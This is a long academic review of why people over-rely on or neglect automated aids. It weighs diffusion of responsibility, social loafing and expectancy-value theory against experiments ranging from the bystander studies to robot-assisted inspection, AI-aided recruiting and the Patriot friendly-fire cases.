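Dzindolet and colleagues call the comparison between aid and self "relative trust" and treat it as a social process. But a cook who checks a roast with a thermometer because she trusts it more than her sense of touch makes the same comparison, and few people would call her choice social. If perceived utility is only an estimate of which source is more accurate, it belongs with the cognitive processes.

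Lee and See explain trust using a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions and intentions lead to behaviour. Trust is an attitude, an emotional evaluation of what a person believes about the automation. Perceived utility, as the framework defines it, is a comparison of two beliefs and comes earlier in the sequence. A person can therefore hold beliefs that favour the automation without trusting it. A nervous passenger, for example, may know that flying is safer than driving and still take the car.

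Lee and See consider trust in automation social because people respond to technology in some of the ways they respond to other people. Testing this requires varying the adviser's identity while keeping people's beliefs about its accuracy the same. If people then respond differently to a human and a machine, something other than perceived accuracy affects their response.

Few of the studies meet this condition. In the 2002 experiments, people disused machines more than human aids, but they may have expected a machine that had failed to keep failing and a person to improve, which would still be a belief about accuracy. Beliefs about the cause of an error can matter too. In *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026), participants decided whether a school should close because of expected snow. The automated forecast erred in one experiment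 because weather is hard to predict, and in the other because the algorithm miscalculated. A miscalculation may point to a fault that will recur, so people could judge it more severely without having any social feeling towards the machine.

Risk provides a better test, since higher stakes do not in themselves make an adviser more accurate. Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn (2016, *In Automation We Trust*) gave 126 participants conflicting suggestions from a human and an automated source. Trust in the human increased as perceived risk increased. Beliefs about accuracy alone would not explain this increase, unless participants thought that people take more care when the stakes are high.

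The moral obligation to rely on oneself is the strongest candidate for a social explanation. More than twice as many students mentioned it with a human aid as with a machine, and it concerns what a person may fairly take from somebody else. The wish to beat the machine may also be social, since it treats the machine as a competitor. In the framework, however, moral obligation bypasses perceived utility, and competition does not appear. Both motives make people rely on themselves, so they help to explain disuse. The misuse that the authority hypothesis was meant to explain requires only a mistaken belief about which source is more accurate.

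## The motivational explanation: diffused responsibility and reduced effort

A person who knows exactly how accurate an aid is can still rely on it too much because she has stopped trying. Dzindolet and colleagues based their motivational explanation on Mosier and Skitka's third hypothesis, diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group feels less responsible because others share the task. The idea comes from research on emergencies, where all the group members were people and the task was to get help.

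### The seizure experiment

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, started from the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York. The *New York Times* had reported that at least 38 people watched the attack and none intervened or called the police. According to *Bystander apathy*, an online account of the research, the errors in the report do not invalidate the experiments the murder inspired.

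In the 1968 experiment, students at New York University sat in separate rooms and discussed college life over an intercom. All the other voices were recordings. Only one microphone worked at a time, so a student could not find out what anyone else was doing. One recorded speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures. On his second turn he began to stammer, asked for help, choked and went silent. The experimenter timed how long the student took to leave the room and report the emergency.

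In the main comparison, each of 52 women thought she was the only witness, one of two or one of five. The last two columns of the table use Darley and Latané's formula, 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, for the chance that at least one of n witnesses helps, where P is each witness's chance of helping.

| Witnesses | Each one reports by the end of the fit | Average time to report | At least one reports | At least one reports, if each acts like a lone witness |
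|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% | 98% |
| 5 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% | 99.99% |

In Steiner's terms, this is a disjunctive task with a process loss. If five people had each behaved like a lone witness, at least one would almost certainly have fetched help by the end of the fit, but five who knew about each other were no more likely to do so than one. They were also slower, and Darley and Latané calculated that after 45 seconds the victim had about a 50% chance of help from a single witness and none from a group of five. The samples were small, with 13 women in each of the smallest and largest conditions, and the difference in speed between one witness and two was not statistically significant.

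Darley and Latané inferred how responsible the students felt from the effect of group size, rather than measuring it. When the students later ticked which of 15 listed thoughts had crossed their minds, their answers did not differ between conditions. Those who believed that others were listening said this had not affected what they did. Many of those who never reported the fit had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so the researchers thought they were still undecided, not indifferent.

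Two other causes could have produced the same result. Blame for doing nothing also spreads across a group, and a witness who cannot see the others may assume that one of them has already gone for help. Both effects grow with the number of witnesses, as diffused responsibility does, so the experiment cannot separate the three. They are partly separable when a person works with an automated aid, because the aid cannot share the blame but is probably already doing the checking.

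In a further condition, the other witness said he was a premedical student who sometimes worked on the emergency wards at Bellevue Hospital. All five women who heard him reported the fit, compared with 62% of those who heard an ordinary student, and they took 60 seconds on average. Five people are too few to show that he made a difference, but nothing suggests that a capable partner made anyone hold back. This may be because fetching the experimenter took no medical skill. The result is a reason to distinguish diffusion of responsibility from the feeling of being dispensable, which should grow with the partner's ability.

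### Feeling responsible, working hard and taking the blame

How responsible people feel, how hard they work and how much blame they get afterwards can vary separately, but discussions of diffused responsibility often conflate them. Suppose a swimming pool installs underwater cameras that sound an alarm when a swimmer stops moving. A lifeguard may feel just as responsible as before but scan the water less often because she is tired. Her colleague may feel that the camera company is now responsible for safety but still scan carefully because the manager is watching him. If someone drowns, a court may blame the manufacturer regardless of how responsible the lifeguard felt or how carefully she was looking.

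Researchers need separate evidence for felt responsibility, effort and blame. To learn how responsible the lifeguard feels, they have to ask her, preferably before she knows how the day turned out. They can observe her effort by recording where she looks. Other people assign blame later, so it can influence her effort only through the blame she expects, which may be too much or too little.

The explanation needs a chain of causes that runs from the shared task to misuse:

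| Link | What a study has to show |
|---|---|
| Sharing the task lowers felt responsibility | People feel less responsible with the aid than without it, on the same task |
| Lower felt responsibility lowers effort | When researchers change only how responsible people feel, people look for less time or open less information |
| Lower effort increases reliance | People who search less follow the aid more, instead of guessing or going by their own first glance |
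| Reliance becomes misuse | Following the aid causes more errors than it prevents |

The seizure experiment is evidence that sharing a task leads to less action, but not for the steps in between in this chain. It also measured a single act that a student either performed or did not, whereas an operator at a console can become slightly less attentive without anyone, including herself, noticing.

Questionnaires alone cannot establish that people work less hard. A meta-analysis of 77 studies by Van Eerde and Thierry, described in *Work Motivation* (Grant and Shin, 2012), found that people's beliefs about effort and reward predicted their intentions and preferences better than their actual effort, performance and choices. An operator who says that she would try less hard with a good aid is reporting an intention, which may not match her actual effort. Later experiments with robots and AI systems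 have tried to observe effort directly.

Effects also shrink as they pass along a causal chain. Suppose that describing an aid as a partner instead of a tool lowers felt responsibility by half a standard deviation. If each one-standard-deviation drop in felt responsibility lowers effort by half a standard deviation, and each one-standard-deviation drop in effort raises reliance by half a standard deviation, the description will increase reliance by an eighth of a standard deviation (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). An experiment would need about 1,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that. The 2001 slide experiment had 91 people in all, so it could easily have missed a real effect of this size.

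### Expectancy, instrumentality and outcome value

Dzindolet and colleagues introduce felt responsibility but almost immediately drop it from their framework in favor of expectancy-value theory. Shepperd (1993), in *Productivity Loss in Performance Groups*, used the theory to sort the causes of low effort in groups: people hold back when they see no reward for contributing, when the group does not seem to need their contribution, or when the drawbacks of contributing are too great.

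Shepperd and Taylor's *Social loafing and expectancy-value theory* (2001) names the theory's three conditions for hard work as expectancy (performance depends on effort), instrumentality (the outcome depends on performance) and outcome value (the outcome is worth achieving). Dzindolet and colleagues define expectancy slightly differently, as how necessary members feel their efforts are to the group's success, so feeling dispensable lowers it.

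Making a task harder can make people feel needed. In a 1982 experiment by Harkins and Petty, students listed uses for an object, either alone or in what they believed were groups of nine. Those in groups loafed when the object was a knife, which has many uses, but not when it was a detached doorknob, presumably because they doubted that the others would think of the same few ideas. In the framework, difficulty also affects perceived utility. A screener who finds an X-ray image hard to read may decide that her judgement matters more than usual, or that she should leave the image to the software. Dzindolet and colleagues do not say which effect is stronger.

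Shepperd pointed out that no study up to 1993 had varied how much the group needed a person's effort while keeping the value of contributing constant. A student who thinks of a rare use for a doorknob is harder to replace, but she may also find the problem more interesting. Researchers could have mistaken interest for a feeling of being needed.

For instrumentality, the framework cites a later experiment by Shepperd. Some participants were told that the best seven groups out of ten would earn a reward. Others were told that members of the best four groups out of 40 would enter a lottery with a single winner, which gave each person one chance in 200. People performed worse in the lottery condition, although they put their chances at about one in four. Dzindolet and colleagues applied this to the battlefield, where many soldiers work with many computers. A soldier who believes the battle will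 go the same way whatever he and his device do has little reason to make an effort.

Outcome value is the importance of the outcome minus the cost of working hard. The evidence for the framework's four sources of cost varies:

- For workload, Dzindolet and colleagues cite the 1993 flight simulation, in which people missed automation failures only when they had other tasks, and a 1989 study by Thackray and Touchstone, which found no difference between aided and unaided people who had a single task. Divided attention predicts the same pattern, so neither study shows that motivation was the cause.
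- They predict that tired operators will rely on an aid more, but cite no experiment on the point.
- They make the same prediction for bored operators, also without an experiment. There is some support from human groups. In a study that Shepperd describes, students working in pairs wrote down more thoughts about a proposed exam when it might affect them than when it was for another college or for students six years later.
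- The trouble of switching between manual and automatic control should keep people with whichever mode they started in. It can therefore cause misuse in someone who began with the automation on and disuse in someone who began by hand.

### The collective effort model

Karau and Williams explained their 1993 results with the collective effort model, a version of expectancy-value theory that divides the path from effort to reward into more steps. A person working alone needs to believe that effort will improve her performance and that her performance will bring her something she wants. In a group, she also has to believe that her performance affects the group's performance, that the group's performance affects the group's outcome, and that she will get something out of that outcome. The model multiplies these steps together, so if any of them is close to zero, she has almost no reason to try.

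An automated aid receives no share of a bonus, so the last step is much as it was when the operator worked alone. A good aid does weaken the step from her own performance to the joint performance, but how much depends on the procedure, because a person who has to confirm every alarm can still ruin the result. The framework combines these steps under expectancy, which makes it hard to tell an operator who thinks "I can't do this well" from one who thinks "it makes no difference whether I do". Training might help the first operator but would not help the second.

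Karau and Williams also gave more weight to how people see themselves and their group. In their model, people work hard in a group they value partly because its success reflects on them. This motive is probably weak in a person who works with an alarm. In the desert-survival experiment, telling students that they and the computer were on the same team had no detectable effect on any measure.

### When checking less is rational

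On a production line, 10% of items are defective. An inspector who looks carefully finds 80% of the defects that reach her. The factory then installs a scanner ahead of her that catches 95% of the defects.

| | Alone | After the scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Items with a defect nobody has found yet | 10% | 0.5% |
| Items in which a careful check finds one | 8% | 0.4% |
| Checks needed per defect found | 12.5 | 250 |

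Working alone, she should check carefully if finding one defect justifies more than 12.5 checks. After the scanner, it has to justify more than 250, or about 226 if she skips the items the scanner has already rejected. These figures assume that the defects the scanner misses are no harder for her to see than others. If they are fainter and she finds only 40% of them, she will need 500 checks to find one.

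Moray and Inagaki objected to the idea of complacency because a person should look less often at a machine that rarely fails, and their objection applies here too. If a check costs $1 and a found defect saves $100, a careful check gains $7 on average when the inspector works alone but loses 60 cents when she works after the scanner, so she should stop checking. By Steiner's formula this is still a process loss, because she and the scanner could catch 99 of every 100 defects and now catch 95. But finding the other four would cost $1,000 in checks and save $400.

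If a missed defect costs the factory $1,000, a careful check after the scanner gains $3 on average, so the team loses if the inspector stops checking. She may stop anyway, because she bears the strain of checking while the factory gets most of the benefit. Suppose a found defect is worth $50 to her, in praise or in trouble avoided, and she values the effort of a check at $1. A check then brings her $4 on average when she works alone, but only 20 cents after the scanner. Shepperd similarly described group work as a social dilemma, in which the choice that suits the individual is bad for the group if everyone makes it.

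Lower effort is also a loss when the inspector overrates the scanner. If it actually catches only 70% of defects, a careful check finds a missed defect in 2.4% of items, and at $100 per defect the check is still worth making. She will not discover the lower catch rate if she has stopped checking. An inspector who checks 100 randomly chosen items a day finds about one missed defect every two and a half days while the scanner works as promised, but about eight a day if it stops working altogether. A few checks can therefore be worth making to test the scanner, even when the value of the defects they find does not cover their cost.

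All of this is close to what expectancy-value theory predicts, because in that theory people weigh effort against its benefits. On that theory, reduced effort harms the team only if the person is wrong about the aid or has different interests from the team. Diffusion of responsibility is the stronger claim that sharing a task lowers effort even when a person's work is just as useful. Researchers could test it by giving two groups of inspectors batches with the same 0.5% of defects, and telling one group that the supplier is excellent and the other that a scanner has already checked the items. A careful check would find equally few defects in both groups' batches, so if the inspectors told about the scanner looked less carefully, dispensability could not explain the difference.

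### Can anyone tell who did the work?

Dzindolet and colleagues conceded that the work of a person with a machine is usually identifiable and evaluated, so they could not generally attribute reduced effort to a lack of identifiability, one of the best-supported causes of loafing. In the 1981 study by Williams and others, students shouted less loudly in supposed groups than alone. When the experimenters gave them individual microphones and told them their own output would be identifiable, they shouted equally loudly in every condition.

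The concession also weakens the case for dispensability. In another of Harkins and Petty's experiments, students watched for signals on a television screen divided into four quadrants. Some thought three other people were watching the same quadrant, and others thought they had one to themselves. Students made more errors only when others were watching the same quadrant and nobody could identify their individual responses. An operator who watches the same gauges as an automated monitor is in a similar position. If her responses really are identifiable, the experiment suggests that having a machine do the same job should not make her careless.

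Operators whose decisions are recorded may still reduce their effort, because identifying people's work increases their effort only if somebody can also evaluate it. Harkins and Jackson showed this in 1985 by asking students to think of uses for an object. Students whose ideas could be traced to them worked harder than anonymous students, but only when they believed that everyone had the same object, so that their results could be compared. In many jobs with automated aids, the employer has a complete record of the decisions but does not know which were right. For example, a baggage screener may clear 400 bags in a shift under her own name, but hardly anyone will open those bags to check her decisions.

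A record of decisions is also least informative about a person's effort when she agrees with the aid. If the software clears a bag and the screener does too, the log looks the same whether she studied the image for ten seconds or pressed the button without looking. Her own contribution is obvious only when she overrules the software. Misuse means agreeing with the aid when it is wrong, so it happens in cases where nobody can see how much work she did. Anonymity may therefore matter more for a person working with a machine than Dzindolet and colleagues assumed.

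### High stakes and the Patriot cases

Dzindolet and colleagues predicted that high stakes encourage disuse, but also that higher rewards would have reduced disuse in their coupon experiments. Both predictions can be right if "effort" means different things in them. In the first, effort means doing the task by hand. In the coupon experiments, the students had already finished the task, so the only effort left was to think about which score was better, and they had at most $5 to gain from that. It seems more plausible that high stakes lead people to use whichever source they believe is more accurate. Higher stakes would then increase reliance in people who trust the aid and reduce it in people who trust themselves, with no general tendency towards disuse.

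Dzindolet and colleagues went further about soldiers, suggesting that "misuse may not exist at all" among such motivated people because failure in combat can be lethal. Two years later, in the Iraq War, American Patriot air-defence missile units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Hawley's (2008) *Avoiding Friendly Fire Incidents Through Performance Assessment* put Patriot's friendly-fire rate at 18% of engagements, or two out of about eleven if each incident counts as one engagement.

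Patriot began as a defence against aircraft, and the Pentagon later spent heavily on improving it against ballistic missiles. According to *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a report from the same Army laboratory that issued the framework, units in both Gulf wars used Patriot successfully against ballistic missiles in fully automatic mode while operators monitored it. The report attributes the friendly-fire engagements to misclassified tracks, which are the system's records of objects in the air. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* discusses the laboratory's assessment of the incidents in terms of automation bias, which it defines broadly as unwarranted over-reliance on automation.

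If that diagnosis is correct, misuse occurs in combat, among people with every reason to try hard. The full framework allows for this because effort depends on expectancy as well as outcome value, whereas the combat prediction considers only outcome value. A soldier who believes that his system is better than he is may feel dispensable however much he cares about the result. Expectancy may also be low because, as Hawley and colleagues argue, operators who only supervise a system tend to lose track of the situation and their skills decay. Extra effort then cannot improve their judgement when it is needed.

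The cases are much weaker evidence that responsibility diffused from the crews to the machine. Armed Forces Journal says that operators with automation bias cede "control responsibility" to the machine, but this describes who controls the engagement. A crew can hand over control and still feel fully responsible for what happens. The laboratory's team was careful not to blame the crews too much, and traced their apparent shortcomings to decisions that software engineers, trainers, commanders and others had made years earlier. That conclusion is about blame and is not evidence of how hard the crews were working.

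It is also uncertain whether the crews' own judgement would have been better, as the definition of misuse requires. They depended on equipment to identify what was in the air, and the other sources they might have checked also had problems. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Defense Department, said in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) that tests in the early 1990s had already identified communications problems when air-defence systems were used to distinguish friend from foe. Without a reliable way to check a classification, even a fully alert crew could have fired.

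High stakes did not clearly favour caution either. A crew that holds fire on a real missile risks its own life and the lives of the people it is defending, while a crew that fires on a friendly aircraft kills the aircrew. Greater penalties for both errors give the crew more reason to be right, but no guidance on whether to believe the machine. Because investigators studied engagements that ended in friendly fire, their findings do not show how often other crews wrongly doubted the system and held fire, which is the error that Dzindolet and colleagues expected to be more common in combat.

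## Experiments on effort and responsibility beside a machine

To test the motivational explanation, researchers need separate measures of effort and felt responsibility, but many experiments measure only performance. Researchers can't tell from a count of missed faults alone whether people searched less carefully, trusted the aid too much or were less ready to call a faint scratch a fault.

### Filling gift bags with a robot

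Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020), in *Social Loafing with Robots*, asked people to fill gift bags with set numbers and colours of cotton balls in six-minute trials. Each participant did this once with their own separate output, while a partner worked independently, and once with a collection box that both partners filled. Some participants worked with a human confederate and others with a robot. The researchers expected people to loaf when they shared the box, and to loaf more with the robot because they would feel less judged by it.

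The number of bags people filled did not differ between conditions, nor did the number they filled incorrectly, but participants reported the least effort when they shared the box with the robot. Feeling less judged would explain this better than dispensability, which fits poorly because participants also thought the robot performed worse than the human confederate, and a weak partner is a reason to work harder.

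The ratings may also be a poor guide to effort. People could have worked equally hard in every condition and found the work less of a strain beside a partner they thought was doing badly. Or their effort may have dropped, but by too little to affect the number of bags. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities because it measured effort only by self-report.

### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

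Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, described the difference in reported effort as a trend and looked for loafing in a task where they could observe effort directly. They analysed data from 42 students aged 22 to 30, who searched pictures of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. Everyone saw the same 320 images in four blocks of 80, with 24 defects in each block. The program blurred each image except a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board a participant uncovered and how long it took.

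One group worked alone, while an industrial robot arm called Panda appeared to inspect other boards behind a partition. The other group received boards that Panda had supposedly checked, with red marks on the defects. They had to find any defects it had missed and remove any wrong marks. Panda actually only moved a webcam over trays of boards, and the researchers had prepared the marks in advance. The marks covered all 72 defects in the first three blocks but only 19 of the 24 in the last block.

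People working alone found an average of 4.23 of the remaining five defects, and people working after the robot found 3.30. These averages fit groups of 22 and 20 people, which would mean the first group found 93 of a possible 110 defects (85%) and the second found 66 of 100 (66%).

The measures of effort showed no such gap. On average, both groups uncovered around nine-tenths of the image area, and both sped up with practice, from about 19 seconds per image in the first block to about 11 in the last two. After the task, both groups agreed with statements that they had felt responsible and had put in a lot of effort, and none of the ratings differed significantly between them. Cymek and colleagues had predicted that people working after the robot would search a smaller area and spend less time on it, but neither of these behavioural measures showed loafing.

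The difference in detection is uncertain. Cymek and colleagues report p = .029 with a Z of −1.83, which implies a one-sided test that considers only whether the robot group did worse. Even then, a Z of −1.83 gives p = .034, and a two-sided test would give .067, above the usual threshold of .05. They had preregistered the study and predicted the direction, which is a reasonable case for a one-sided test, but the result depends on five defects and 42 people.

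The finding that effort did not differ is no more secure. The statistical comparisons of area and time left out the last block, the one where detection differed, although average search times in that block were also similar. With groups this small, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in felt responsibility only if the difference was nearly 0.9 standard deviations. It could easily have missed a drop of half a standard deviation, especially since the researchers measured responsibility with a single question at the end.

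People and robot together still did better than either alone. Assuming nobody removed a correct mark, they found 22.3 of the 24 defects in the last block, compared with 19 for the robot's marks alone and about 19 for a typical person working alone. If the people working with the robot had searched as successfully as the other group, the total would have been 23.2. Process loss in Steiner's sense was therefore about one defect in 24.

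### Looking without seeing

Cymek and colleagues suggest that people working after the robot kept moving the mouse over the boards but paid less attention to what they uncovered. They cite a 2012 experiment by Manzey and others in which people using an automated assistant opened the information they needed to detect its error but did not notice the error. Afterwards, they did not know what the information had been. In a 2007 study by Sarter and others, most pilots looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

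If this is what happened, search time and area are inadequate measures of effort, because a person can keep up the movements while thinking about something else. But Cymek and colleagues did not measure attention separately. They inferred that people were less attentive from the defects they missed, which is the result inattention is supposed to explain. They recommend that future studies use EEG to record mental engagement. A simpler check would be to interrupt people occasionally and ask what they have just uncovered.

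Participants could also have paid less attention without loafing. Someone who searched carefully through the first three blocks saw the robot mark all 72 defects. From that record, she could be 95% confident that it missed no more than about 4% of defects, or one in a block of 24. It then missed five. The robot's perfect start could have made her complacent, as the reliable monitoring routine did in the flight simulator, without making her feel any less responsible for the boards.

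People working after the robot may also have become more reluctant to call something a defect. People working alone had marked defects throughout the session, whereas those working after the robot had gone through 240 images in which every real defect was already marked. When they came to a faint unmarked scratch, they had good reason to think it was harmless. In signal detection terms, their criterion may have risen while their sensitivity stayed the same. The published results do not distinguish a higher criterion from lower sensitivity, because they give the number of defects people found but not how often people marked a sound part.

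Loafing could also be greater at work than in the laboratory. The participants knew they were in a study, although the experimenters could not see their screens. Their only contact with Panda was a demonstration, its picture, its marks and the sound of it moving. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, Onnasch expects people to lose much more motivation in long shifts with routine tasks and little monitoring or feedback. That is plausible, but the 90-minute experiment did not test it.

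### Feeling in control beside a robot

In a separate line of research, people report their sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their consequences. *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency* (Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) used a game in which a balloon inflated on a screen towards a pin. Participants could stop it by tapping a cube. They lost fewer points the later they stopped it, but lost the most if it burst.

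In the first experiment, 30 people played half of the 120 rounds alone and half with Cozmo, a small robot with its own cube. If Cozmo stopped the balloon, the participant lost nothing. After each round, participants saw how many points they had lost and rated how much control they had felt over the outcome, from 1 to 8. In the rounds where they stopped the balloon themselves, their ratings averaged 6.50 when playing alone and 6.23 when Cozmo could have acted but had not. They lost slightly fewer points in the rounds with Cozmo, so worse results do not explain the lower rating.

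The second experiment replaced the robot with an old air pump that sometimes broke down before the balloon burst, which had the same effect on the game as a tap from Cozmo. Another 30 people rated their control at 5.72 with the old pump and 5.82 with a new pump that never broke down, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the third experiment, people played with Cozmo on one day and with a human confederate on another. The 26 people in the analysis rated their control at 6.58 when they played alone and 6.28 with a partner, and the drop did not differ significantly between the human and the robot.

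Ciardo and colleagues concluded that people feel less in control beside something that seems to act intentionally. The comparison with the pump supports this less strongly than it appears to. Sense of control dropped by 0.27 points with the robot and 0.10 with the pump, but in different groups of people, and the researchers report no direct test of whether those drops differed. Participants also relied on the two devices to intervene about equally often, in 31% of the shared rounds with the robot, Cozmo, and 35% of those with the faulty old pump. Only their sense of control suggests that they treated the robot as a partner.

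These experiments did not measure effort or ask people how responsible they felt. The review *Social Agency as a continuum* proposes that a weaker sense of agency may contribute to both diffusion of responsibility and social loafing. That would connect the balloon game to the 2001 framework, but an experiment still has to show that people who feel less in control then try less hard.

If the conclusion about intentional action is right, it also limits how far the finding applies. Navare, Ciardo and colleagues (2024) likewise found in *When performing actions with robots* that people's sense of acting jointly with a robot depended on whether they saw it as intentional. A warning light or a contrast detector is more like the pump than like Cozmo. A conversational AI system may be more like Cozmo, but it has no body, and Ciardo and colleagues thought that embodiment might matter.

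### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether a better aid makes people work less. He hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform to decide which job applicants to interview. Each read 44 applications and was supposed to judge only mathematical ability. The applications were built from a survey of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua knew how well each applicant had done in mathematics. The recruiters received their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, and up to $20 more for accuracy.

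Dell'Acqua randomly gave the recruiters no AI or one of three AI systems, which were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always. He told the recruiters with AI how accurate their system was. The first 12 applications were practice with feedback. The table covers the other 32, for the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. Its figures for each AI system are the average for recruiters without AI plus his estimate of that system's effect.

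| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time | AI almost always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter's decisions that were correct | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Clicks to open information, per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

Dell'Acqua's main conclusion, that recruiters did better with the worse AI, is based on a ten-point score that combines accuracy with confidence. Recruiters whose AI was 75% accurate scored 0.2 points higher than those whose AI was 85% accurate (p = .06, or .05 with more controls). The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of correct decisions (p = .52).

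The recruiters with the 85% system did not clearly loaf. They spent 1.4 seconds less per application than recruiters without AI, well within the margin of error, and opened just as much information. The change in effort came from recruiters with the worse system, who took ten seconds longer. This resembles social compensation in human groups, but it could also mean that they disagreed with the system more often and needed time to decide what to do.

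The recruiters with the 85% system were right only 74% of the time, although they would have been right 85% of the time if they had copied every recommendation. In every 100 applications, they must therefore have rejected about 11 more correct recommendations than incorrect ones, so their lower accuracy did not come from following the system too much overall.

In Dell'Acqua's estimates, recruiters with the 85% system did slightly better than those with no AI, though not significantly. Later retellings have exaggerated the result. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's claim in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none at all.

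The study also includes a formal model in which a recruiter can either make a fixed effort and be certain of the right answer, or skip it and act on the machine's signal. She makes the effort only when the signal leaves her unsure enough. Suppose avoiding the effort is worth a tenth as much to her as a correct decision. If the machine is right 85% of the time, she checks everything and the team is always right. If it is right 95% of the time, she stops checking and the team is right 95% of the time. The more accurate machine makes the team less accurate, even though the recruiter's choice is sensible given the value she places on her effort.

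The model assumes that effort guarantees the right answer, but these recruiters were wrong on more than a quarter of applications when they worked without AI. The model also describes only dispensability and leaves out the recruiter's feelings of responsibility. Dell'Acqua asked the recruiters afterwards whether they had felt personally responsible for their decisions, but he does not report how the answers differed between groups.

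### Responsibility and effort with AI teammates

In more recent studies, researchers have asked people directly how they divide responsibility with an AI system. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies, with a total of about 1,800 participants, in which people put more responsibility on the human member of a team when the other member was an AI than when both were human. If machines diffused responsibility as people do, the person's share should have been about as small beside an AI as beside a colleague.

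Participants read about a two-member team in a bank that had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. The description did not reveal which member had caused it. Participants then rated how responsible one human member was, from 0 to 100. In some versions they imagined being that person, and in others they judged somebody else. The last column gives the difference in standard deviations.

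| Study | Participants | Whose responsibility | Beside an AI | Beside a human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Own | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 2, serious harm | 602 in both versions | Another person's | 65.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| 2, minor harm | | Another person's | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 296 | Own | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| 4, judging another | 601 in both versions | Another person's | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
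| 4, judging oneself | | Own | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

In the second study, people saw the AI as less autonomous than a human colleague, and this statistically accounted for the difference in responsibility. Nyilasy and colleagues found no support for two other explanations, that people feel threatened by AI at work or that they think it lacks a mind. In the fourth study, participants judged themselves eight to ten points more leniently than they judged others, whether their teammate was a human or an AI. They showed a self-serving bias, but did not use the AI as a special excuse.

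The result is consistent across the four studies, though Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister them. It does not contradict the framework outright, because no participant judged a person who had worked alone. People could assign an AI less of the responsibility than they would assign a colleague, but still assign it some. The studies also concern blame after an imagined mistake, and someone who would accept the blame for a bad loan may still have read the application carelessly. But they make it harder to assume that effects found in human groups are equally strong when people work with machines.

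*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found much smaller effects in the same direction. People divided responsibility between a decision-maker and an adviser. When the decision-maker had followed selfish advice, the adviser's share averaged 37.8 if the adviser was human and 35.7 if it was an AI. For generous advice, the figures were 37.5 and 35.0. Both differences are about a tenth of a standard deviation. When the decision-maker had ignored the advice, there was no difference between human and AI advisers.

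Evidence on effort with AI teammates is thinner. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026) adapted social loafing questionnaires for pairs of people who held discussions with a generative AI agent. It compared three ways of presenting the agent, called Roundtable, Peripheral and Breakout. Participants with flexible preferences reported about the same amount of loafing in all three, while those with stronger preferences reported less in the Roundtable mode. The overall test for the group with stronger preferences is borderline, since the published statistic (5.76 with two degrees of freedom) corresponds to p = .056, not the printed .046. These comparisons are between ways of using the agent, so they don't show whether people loaf more with an agent than without one.

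Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025), in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, compared teams with and without an AI member in a virtual-reality task that depended on coordinated movement. Teams with an AI performed worse than all-human teams, especially when the task was harder. The people in them communicated less and were less engaged, which is consistent with social loafing, but they were also more aroused, which would be unexpected if they had relaxed and left the work to the AI. An AI that disrupted the team's coordination could have produced all of these results. The effects lasted even as people's opinion of the AI improved, so a low opinion of it is probably not the main cause.

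### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To isolate diffusion of responsibility, an experimenter would have to change only who is responsible for the result. Two groups of inspectors could check the same boards after the same scanner, with the same marks appearing at the same moment. The experimenter would tell both groups how accurate the scanner is, then tell one group that each inspector alone is responsible for the finished batch and the other that the inspector shares that responsibility with the company that runs the scanner.

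If responsibility diffuses, inspectors in the second group should feel less responsible, search less carefully and miss more of the defects that the scanner missed. The other explanations predict no difference between the groups. The scanner is equally good in both, so an inspector's effort is equally dispensable and she has the same reason to trust the scanner. Its marks are equally convenient as a shortcut, and the same other tasks compete for her attention.

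Being answerable for a result usually brings consequences, which makes the effect of feeling responsible hard to isolate. An inspector who expects to take all the blame has more to lose from a missed defect and may search harder for that reason alone. The experimenter can reduce this problem by giving both groups the same feedback and the same personal bonus for accuracy. Asking inspectors separately how much blame they expect and how responsible they feel would show whether the problem remained.

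The experiment has to measure each step from diffused responsibility to misuse. Inspectors should rate their responsibility early in the task, before the scanner makes an obvious mistake. The experimenter should record search time and area, and occasionally ask inspectors what they have just uncovered, to detect looking without seeing. Counting false marks as well as missed defects would show whether inspectors had become less able to see defects or only less willing to report them. If the second group felt less responsible but searched just as carefully, the results would not support the explanation that diffused responsibility leads to misuse by making people search less carefully.

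In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants played the role of someone overseeing an automated system, and support software offered them one, two, four or six actions to choose from. The experiment measured how responsible they thought the overseer, the system and its developer were, along with their decision time and accuracy. Participants felt less responsible when offered one action than when offered two, four or six. Decision time and accuracy also varied significantly with the number of actions.

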